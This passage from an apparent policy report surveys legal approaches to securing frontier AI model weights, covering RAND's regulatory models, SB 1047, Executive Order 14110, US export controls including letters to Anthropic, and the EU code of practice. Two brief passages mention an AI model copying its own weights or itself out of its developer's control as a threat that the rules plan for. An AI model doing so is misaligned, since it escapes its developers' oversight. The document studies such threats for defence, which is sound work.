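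Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that failed an audit would get a deadline for fixing the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, the institute could fine it. For the worst violations, the study gives the example of a $10 million fine plus $5 million a day, with total fines capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. For repeated or severe violations, the institute could also halt training or deployment. This power resembles suspending a licence, but the study does not say whether a developer would need its plan approved before it began training. Without that requirement, a developer could train a dangerous model before any dispute over its security was settled.

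The second model extends FedRAMP to AI developers. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and a new clause in federal purchasing rules would make it binding on suppliers. RAND's security levels SL1 to SL3 would apply to models that handle ordinary personal or financial data, SL4 to those used for purposes such as law enforcement, and SL5 to those that handle Secret and Top Secret material. Developers would choose from a list of accredited assessors and receive authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years.

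In the third model, developers form a consortium that sets standards, arranges outside audits and publishes a register of certified AI models. Joining is voluntary, but members agree to accept its decisions. In the fourth, the government helps developers with technical standards, intelligence about attackers, mock attacks and background checks on staff, but there is no common standard to enforce.

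| Model | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce institute | Halt to training or deployment | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Loss of authorisation to supply agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Loss of certification, with publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | None | Low | Low | Low |

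Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be warranted if AI could cause a catastrophe, but lighter arrangements may be enough if the risks are more moderate.

### Do the cases support the ratings?

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the cases best support those for compliance. Some power companies disregarded voluntary standards, and healthcare organisations and defence contractors left basic gaps when they assessed themselves. A mandatory scheme with independent checks can reasonably be expected to achieve more compliance. But auditors found widespread violations of the health rules even though they were mandatory, and the mandatory chemical rules lapsed. The "high" rating for a Commerce institute assumes that Congress would pay for enough inspectors and keep the law in force.

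Less evidence supports the security ratings. None of the cases shows that a regulator got private companies to withstand a foreign intelligence service, and the nuclear rules do not require operators to do so. RAND's "high" rating is best read as describing how demanding the rules could be. Even the study's top tier is meant to reach only about SL3 and SL4.

The "medium" rating may be too high for federal authorisation, whose top tier requires SL5. No developer can yet meet that level, so strict enforcement would keep every commercial frontier model out of classified work. Experience with cloud services suggests that agencies would find a way round the rule. A developer could also avoid the strictest requirements by applying only for a lower tier, or avoid all of them by not selling to the government.

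The grid's industry certification scheme depends on powers granted by government, as Mitch and colleagues argue, but the payment card scheme relies on contracts, contrary to their account. An AI consortium might manage without government powers if some other company could cut off a developer that failed its audit. Cloud providers are the obvious candidates, but several of the largest would have a conflict of interest because they build frontier models or have invested in companies that do.

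The low ratings for voluntary collaboration look right, and events since the study make it look weaker still. It depends on the government continuing to offer help, and DHS has declined to provide even voluntary watchlist checks for chemical plants. Intelligence sharing relies partly on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the law's latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026. Some of Mitch and colleagues' interviewees also complained that government warnings were often not useful and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact.

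Another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), asked 24 US experts to evaluate 11 categories of measures and found limited optimism about their feasibility. This is a further reason for caution, but only an indirect check on the four models, because the survey covered much more than security and took place in early 2025.

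### The objections about innovation and box-ticking

The cases partly support the objection that mandatory rules favour large companies. Small healthcare providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires, and many small firms say security rules are a serious barrier to defence work. Companies with fewer than 50 employees often have no security team to handle the paperwork.

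This is less of a problem for frontier developers, which are few and mostly rich, as long as the law applies only to them. RAND's sketch is not clearly limited to them. Its lowest tier has no minimum size, and every developer covered would have to meet baseline controls, which the study suggests could be roughly SL3. Read literally, the sketch could require a university laboratory that trained a small model to have about the same protection as the leading companies are thought to have now. Congress could fix this by exempting everyone below the top tier.

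The loss of speed is harder to avoid, because strict controls on access to weights slow researchers down however much money their employer has. Chinese developers without similar rules may benefit, but they would benefit much more from stealing a finished model. Companies sometimes support security rules. The chemical industry wanted its security programme reinstated, and Murray points out that steady rules had let companies plan their security budgets years ahead.

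Mitch and colleagues worry most about box-ticking under the two government-led models, because companies that had no part in writing the rules may do only the minimum. They expect industry leadership to encourage more genuine effort, but their own evidence does not fit this very well. The clearest example of companies being certified without being secure is the payment card scheme, which is industry-led. Mitch and colleagues also expect an AI consortium to write fairly prescriptive rules too.

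Mock attacks are a more promising remedy. Commercial testers typically spend two to three months on one. A CISA team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network as a foreign state would, which is closer to what a test of SL4 would require. But CISA lost some of that team in the government cuts of early 2025.

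## 2023 and 2024: licensing is proposed and does not become law

In 2023 some of the companies that would have needed a licence asked the government to require one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards, roughly the power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. But the standards Altman suggested mostly concerned what a model might do, such as copying itself out of the company's control, and he said little about who might steal it.

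Later that month, Microsoft published a plan that dealt with security more directly. It proposed licensing developers of highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them. The data centres' operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements. In July CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, answered a White House consultation by proposing that the government track data centres able to produce frontier models and hold them to minimum cybersecurity standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licensing law in September. Their conditions for a licence included risk management, testing before release and incident reports, but not protection of the weights.

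None of these plans defined the attacker that a licensed developer should be able to stop, and a full licensing system needed an act of Congress. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that existing powers could supply only parts of such a system. It also considered the Atomic Energy Act, the basis of nuclear licensing. The Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, which an advanced model might work out from public sources, so the Energy Department could in theory require permits for such models. LawAI thought this somewhat unlikely, partly because a court might find that it violated First Amendment protections for speech.

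Licensing generally faces a free-speech objection, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats it as one of the main litigation risks. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks model weights may be easier to restrict, because they are instructions to a computer that no human can read. The objection should also be weaker against a duty to guard weights than against a duty to get a licence before publishing them, at least when the developer wants to keep them secret anyway.

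### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, while Congress was considering licensing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House's request, including one to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They said they would give access only to staff whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a suitably secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats.

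The commitment covered unreleased models, but only those more powerful than the models then on the market, such as GPT-4. The companies promised only to protect weights as they protected their most valuable trade secrets. That standard reflects a company's own losses rather than the public's.

The commitments also gave nobody a right to check the defences. The Federal Trade Commission might have sued a developer that broke its promise, since it can sue companies for deceptive practices. LawAI notes that the commission's data-security cases have often ended in settlements requiring better security and outside audits. However, the law is designed to protect consumers, and the victims of an attack using stolen weights might never have been the developer's customers. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

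### Executive Order 14110

President Biden made some security reporting compulsory three months later. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make developers report how they protected training against "sophisticated threats", who owned and held the model weights, the physical and digital measures protecting the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

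The order did not define a sophisticated threat or require a developer to withstand one. A company could have admitted that a criminal gang was able to steal its weights and still have complied.

This limit came largely from the part of the Act that Biden used. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, identifies it as Title VII, which allows the government to gather information. Title I is much stronger because it lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials and services. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory have allocated scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, which could have included security. It calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act and notes that no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

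Even Title VII gave the government more access than it used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), notes that Title VII allows officials to inspect a company's "premises or property". The bureau, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed the permanent rule in September. Developers would have reported every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The rule did not provide for site visits or mock attacks, so the government would have had to rely largely on companies' own accounts. Self-reporting had already worked badly for health records and defence contractors.

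The bureau expected the rule to impose a small burden, covering between zero and 15 companies and taking them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or the working time of two or three people. The objections were mainly about presidential power. At a House hearing in March 2024, Neil Chilson argued that the president had no authority to impose these duties on private companies, and that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production (The Washington Times, 2024). LawAI found the main legal arguments against the order dubious but agreed that it was unusual, because earlier surveys under the Act had recorded an industry's condition at one moment, while developers would have had to keep reporting indefinitely.

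No court settled the question. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order, one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the reporting requirements, and the proposed rule never took effect.

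The order did leave a legal precedent. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein argued that Biden's order made it harder for the company to claim that the Act did not apply to AI at all. While the Act remains in force, a later president could demand security reports again, but a successor could cancel the requirement just as quickly.

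### California's SB 1047

California's legislature came much closer to requiring developers to defend against defined classes of attacker. In August 2024 it passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of those models.

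Before training such a model, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

"Advanced persistent threat" is a standard term in cybersecurity for a skilled, well-funded attacker who gets into a network and stays there. SB 1047 defined it as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several means of attack, such as hacking, physical entry and deception. Such an adversary typically aims to steal information or undermine an organisation's work.

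The definition covers a broad class of attacker. Both a rich criminal syndicate and a leading intelligence service on a top-priority operation could fit it, though RAND places the defences against them at SL3 and SL5 respectively. The bill required protections that were reasonable given the risks, including this attacker, but did not require the developer to defeat the attacker. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also consider whether its safety and security protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. Common industry practice would therefore still have been a measure of reasonable care, though not a conclusive one.

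SB 1047 therefore set a "reasonable care" standard, but it also named a strong attacker, so a developer that had prepared only for amateurs could hardly have argued that state-backed theft was outside its duty. The duty began before training, so it also covered models that a company never released.

#### Audits and penalties

Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted material. The state attorney general could have seen the full audit report, while the public would have received a redacted version. A state agency would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so the first audits might have taken place without them. The bill did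 not expressly require auditors to test the defences with mock attacks.

If someone stole the weights and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

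The legislature changed the enforcement provisions considerably before passing the bill. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, quotes an earlier version.

| Provision | Earlier version | Version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Protections | Appropriate to the risks | Reasonable, and appropriate to the risks |
| Fines on developers | For any violation from 2026 | Only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
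| Court orders to a developer | Only if the model had caused such harm or posed such a risk | For any violation |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

A developer with weak security would thus have faced no fine until someone exploited the weakness or the danger became imminent. The theft of its weights would arguably have counted as theft of property and triggered the fine, but the loss would already have been permanent. The attorney general's better tool was a court order, which could force a developer to improve its defences before a theft.

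#### The arguments and the veto

The forum post argues that SB 1047 would punish developers for something they could not prevent, because no company can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of its network. Some of RAND's experts were just as pessimistic about keeping out the strongest states. But one reply to the post points out that the clause required appropriate protections and did not make a developer liable for every successful attack. This is true even of the earlier version of the text. Developers still had some reason to worry, because a court judging their defences after a theft would know which weakness the thief had used.

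The post also objects that an auditor with access to a developer's systems gives attackers another route in, and that staff are likely to trust an email from their own auditor. This objection applies to any inspection scheme, so inspectors would need strong security themselves.

OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic had asked the legislature to reduce enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and after the amendments it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

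Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a later California Assembly analysis, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main objections were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

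This criticism is reasonable for a general AI safety law but weak when applied to the security clause. The most expensive models are usually the ones most worth stealing, and a thief can use them dangerously whatever the developer intended. Newsom did not cite the duty to defend against sophisticated attackers as a reason for his veto, but the veto blocked that duty along with the rest of the bill. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes as a pared-back successor centred on public disclosure. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in both SB 1047 and Biden's order.

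### A federal review office

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in Congress on 19 December 2024. An outline that Romney and three of these colleagues had published in April included a licence for releasing a frontier model. The bill replaced the licence with a review by a new office in the Commerce Department. Developers would test their models and notify the office before release. The office would have up to 90 days to review a model and could block its release if it posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that were not sufficiently mitigated.

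The bill handled weight security separately. CISA, working with the National Security Agency and others, would develop or choose cybersecurity standards to protect weights and other sensitive information. Developers would have to implement these standards and report on their progress, and the office could set up ways to verify their reports. Involving the National Security Agency was sensible because it knows far more than a state attorney general or a private auditor about how intelligence services attack networks. But the bill did not define an attacker or give CISA a deadline for the standards, although it gave the new office one year for most of its own rules.

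It also left a gap for internal models, because its definition of a covered model included only those "accessible to users in the United States". A developer that had released one such model would have had to follow the standards, which could have protected its unreleased weights too. But a company that kept all its frontier models for its own staff could have argued that the law did not apply to it.

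Developers could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking any part of the law, including the security standards. Unlike SB 1047's fines, these did not depend on harm, so a developer could have been fined for weak defences before anyone stole the weights. Knowingly releasing a model that the office had blocked could have led to ten years in prison. It is less clear whether the office could have blocked a release for poor security alone, since its power to block releases concerned the risks posed by the model.

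The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after its introduction. Federal bills in 2026 again proposed outside examination, in some cases by government-licensed private assessors.

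## Conditions on chips, computing and exports, from January 2025

Ten days after Romney's bill expired, the Commerce Department used an existing law to issue detailed security standards for storing AI models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology out of the United States. A developer doesn't need a licence to train a model in Texas, but it does need one to send chips or weights to a data centre in Brazil if the department has put them on its control list. The department can attach security conditions to the licence. It can also waive the licence requirement for every company that meets a published standard.

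Export law also covers some activity inside the United States. If a company in California gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The new standards came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. The bureau reasoned that exporting a leading model raises the risk of theft even when the recipient is trustworthy and in an allied country, because a thief can copy the weights and send them anywhere instantly. The worldwide requirement also let the bureau offer waivers in return for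 better security.

#### The control on weights

The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those whose developers had published the weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It put no new restriction on customers who used a model through the developer's servers.

The threshold could also rise without any action by the bureau. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted any model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best open model. Each stronger open model would therefore have released some closed models from the control. This was sensible because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one.

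The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the data centre used to train them had controlled US chips. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to any recipient with headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies from these 19 countries could keep weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. But the storage site had to meet the rule's standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. An American developer that wanted to run its newest model from a data centre in London would have had to meet these standards or apply for a licence.

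#### The data-centre authorisations

The same standards applied to companies that wanted large numbers of chips abroad. A company from one of the 19 countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation, which let it build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Companies from most other countries could apply for a "national" authorisation, which covered one country at a time and could depend on assurances from that country's government.

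The bureau made these authorisations valuable by limiting what everyone else could buy. In most countries outside the allied group, all large buyers using ordinary licences could together have bought the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2027, or up to twice that if the country's government gave assurances. A single company with a national authorisation could have had about 320,000 in the same country.

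#### The security standards

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions in a supplement to the rule.

| Area | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| General security | FedRAMP's "High" standard for cloud services, plus nine further controls |
| Model weights | Storage on devices that no other organisation uses; a monitored limit on how fast data can leave through any interface that reaches the weights |
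| Buildings | No windows in server areas; constant guard patrols, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Vetting for anyone with unescorted access; no one who has worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country; an insider-threat programme |
| Ownership | No control or influence by embargoed countries, judged partly by the tests for companies that handle classified information |

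The interface requirements were the most specific to AI. The operator had to work out how much data each interface needed to send for its legitimate purpose, and prevent it from sending more. If the weights could leak through the interface at that rate within six months, the interface had to allow only defined tasks, such as answering prompts. A one-terabyte file would leak in six months at an average of about 63 kilobytes a second. Unlike SL4, the rule did not require hardware to enforce the limit.

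The supplement did not name an attacker that the data centre had to stop. It told operators to assess the "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary", but let them choose which adversary to consider. The vetting rules show that the bureau was worried about foreign intelligence services, but an operator could have complied without showing that it could keep one out. The measures look closest to SL3 on RAND's scale, with a few features of SL4.

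An outside assessor had to confirm every year that the data centre met the general security standard. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The bureau could see the results and audit the site itself. This was a clear improvement on the self-reporting the bureau had proposed four months earlier. The nine further controls included physical penetration testing, in which testers try to get into the building. But the supplement did not provide for government teams to attack the network as a foreign state would.

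An operator that broke the conditions could lose its authorisation in one country or worldwide, and the bureau could refuse it chips, even if no theft had occurred.

#### What the rule left out

The rule's largest gap was that none of its storage standards applied to a developer that trained its models in the United States and kept them there, because that developer exported nothing. The bureau was using an export law, which limited the copies it could protect. The gap makes little sense for security, because a spy who copies weights in Iowa can send them to the same places as one who copies them in London.

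The rule warned American cloud companies that they risked aiding an illegal export if they helped to train a controlled model in the United States for a customer based outside the allied group. They were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the model abroad, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. They did not have to ask how well the customer would guard the weights.

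### Withdrawal without a replacement

Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, and the main security standards from 15 January 2026. But in May 2025 the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a new one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Technology companies and allied governments had protested against the original rule.

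The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and CustomsMobile's copy from August 2026, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still contains the data-centre standards. American law therefore had a fairly detailed standard for protecting model weights that nobody had to follow.

In the meantime, the government negotiated large chip sales one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not describe the security standard or the attackers it was meant to stop. Terms negotiated for a single sale can be as strict as a general rule and can suit a particular site better, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are strict, and the next buyer may get easier ones.

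### The letters to Anthropic

In June 2026 the department used export law directly against a developer. The regulations allow it to send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for something that would otherwise not need one. The department can send the letter in response to a risk, without showing that the company has broken a rule.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or providing them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Just Security's *Legal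 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo said the secretary had acted under the 2018 Act and called the action a significant new application of it.

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to be sure it complied with the US order (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Companies that sell to the public often do not know their users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationalities.

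The June letter was much stricter on foreign staff than the Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted permanent, regular employees of companies from the 19 countries, so Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working with the weights. The letter had no such exemption. It restricted people by nationality, regardless of vetting, even though American employees can also steal weights and foreign employees may be helping to protect them.

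#### How the restriction ended

About two weeks later, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Everyone else abroad still needed a licence.

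A further letter on 30 June, addressed to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as also covering deemed exports, so foreign staff no longer needed a licence.

#### What the episode means for security duties

The government evidently needs no licensing system or new law to stop a developer from offering its best models, and it can do so within a day. That gives it a great deal of leverage, which in principle it could use to demand better security. The department could require a licence until the developer showed that a defined class of attacker could not take its weights. However, Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign militaries might use the models, which is a different problem from theft. The "protocols and standards"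 may include security measures, but the public cannot tell.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the department's position for years that a company exported nothing when it let foreigners remotely use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Typing questions to Mythos seems to be this kind of use. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of export law from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model.

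The argument for control is much stronger when a foreign employee can read or copy the weights themselves, because the company is then giving that person the technology. Security duties mostly concern this kind of access. A court could reject the June order as it applied to customers and still accept a licence requirement for access to weights.

Even so, a letter to one company is a poor way to set a lasting standard, because its competitors have no duty to improve and the company cannot prepare for terms it has not seen. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* called export controls a "blunt tool" for restricting a model. They would be less blunt if the department published the security standard developers must meet to avoid a letter.

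### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule came out on 19 November 2026. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it dealt mainly with Chinese companies renting, in other countries, the advanced American chips they could not freely buy. Wiley traces this gap in the export rules to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power remotely was not an export, a view it confirmed in 2014.

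The new rule gets round the old advice by controlling the chips instead of the computing service. The exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That is about 760 H100 chips. The rule counts data centres together if they work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

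The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia starts to serve a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, it needs a licence then, even if it was not a party to the original export. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

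The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents do not need these licences if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

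The rule's most important change for model weights is to remove them from the control list, as part of formally rescinding most of the Diffusion Rule. The waiver that tied weight storage to security standards therefore no longer has any effect. Instead, data centres and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. This is useful against a company that rents chips under its own name or through a subsidiary, but it does not require anyone to protect weights from theft.

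The rule might make stolen weights somewhat less valuable, since a thief needs computing power to run them. But running a single copy of most models takes far fewer than 760 H100s, and the thief could also use Chinese chips. The effect would be greater for a company that wanted to serve millions of customers with a stolen model or train it further.

In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. Limits on which countries and companies can get chips would not by themselves protect model weights in the United States. To do that, Congress would have to add a condition on how chip recipients guard their models.

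### Could the same conditions apply at home?

Frontier developers depend on large numbers of chips, bought or rented, so a rule that let them have chips only if they reached, say, SL4 would be hard to ignore. Export controls would be difficult to use for this, however, because selling chips or renting out a server to an American company in the United States is not normally an export.

The government could get round this by using the rules on deemed exports. Leading developers employ many foreign nationals, some of whom need access to weights. The department could put weights back on the control list, require a licence for foreign employees' access, and waive that requirement for developers that meet a security level. The Diffusion Rule had nearly all of these parts, but its exemption for regular employees placed no conditions on developers. A developer could still avoid the requirement by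 giving only Americans access to the weights, though it would lose a lot of talent. It might also argue in court that a standard for the whole company goes beyond what export law permits.

The department could also attach security conditions to permission to expand abroad. The Diffusion Rule's universal authorisation already imposed a condition on a company's operations as a whole, by limiting the share of its computing power that an American company could place abroad. The department could offer a similar authorisation to companies that secure their data centres at home as well as abroad. It could also try to add a security condition to the November rule's exemption for American companies in the five added countries, which already depends on reporting. Neither measure would bind a developer that was content to stay in the United States.

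LawAI suggested allocating scarce chips under the Defense Production Act, which would cover even purely domestic sales. The argument for doing so would weaken if chips became plentiful.

A new statute would be much safer legally, because Congress can regulate sales between American companies directly. It could bar chip sellers and cloud providers from supplying any frontier developer that lacks a current security certificate. Congress would have to choose carefully where to apply the control, because developers get computing power in different ways.

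| How the developer gets its computing power | Condition on cloud providers | Condition on chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from a cloud provider | Applies | Applies only through the provider |
| Owns data centres and buys chips | Does not apply | Applies to new purchases |
| Owns data centres and designs its own chips | Does not apply | Mostly does not apply |

A cloud rule would not cover a developer that owns its data centres, and no cloud provider would routinely scrutinise that developer. A provider controls the building and the hardware, but it usually cannot tell whether a developer vets its researchers or whether one of them has shared a password. A certificate based only on the provider's inspection would not account for many of the insiders in RAND's SL3 attacker class.

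A condition on chip sales applies to more developers, but only when they buy chips. A company with a large stock of chips could keep training for years after failing an inspection. The November rule suggests a solution, since it controls later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. A domestic law could likewise allow developers to use frontier-scale computing only while they maintain security, though that would come close to a licence to train.

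Either approach would be hardest to apply to Google, which trains Gemini largely on chips it designs and in its own data centres, so it does not have to rely on Nvidia or an outside cloud company. A law that worked only through suppliers would therefore bind many of Google's competitors more tightly than Google. To treat them equally, Congress would have to place the security duty on developers directly.

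## The EU AI Act and its code of practice, from July 2025

The European Union's 2024 AI Act already places a security duty directly on developers. Article 55 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to an American company that sells access to its model in Europe, even if it keeps the weights in Texas. The company does not need a licence or anyone's approval before it trains or releases the model.

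The Act does not define "adequate" or specify which attackers a provider should stop. Its recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law. One of them mentions model theft, accidental leaks and cyberattacks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. To fill in the details, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025.

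The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and the AI Diffusion Rule. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

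### The Security Goal

Under the code, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least three groups.

| Attacker | The code's definition |
|---|---|
| Non-state external threats | Attackers comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. |
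| Insider threats | People or AI models with access to sensitive resources, such as senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have got inside. Accidental leaks also count. |
| Other expected threat actors | None |

The first definition closely follows RAND's description of an outside attacker at SL3, with euros in place of dollars. SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule gave no figures for an attacker's staff, budget or time, so the code comes closer than either to a design basis threat. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the whole threat that a plant must defeat, while the code sets only a minimum and leaves each company to define the rest.

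The figures could also become harder to interpret as AI agents make small teams more capable. The code does not settle whether the agents count as part of the attackers' equipment. If they do, the duty becomes stricter as AI improves, without anyone amending the code. A company could argue instead that "comparable to ten professionals" means the amount of work ten people can do, however the attackers do it.

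The code counts AI models as possible insiders, so a signatory has to plan for a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, as well as for a person who tries to steal them.

#### How the goal rises with capability

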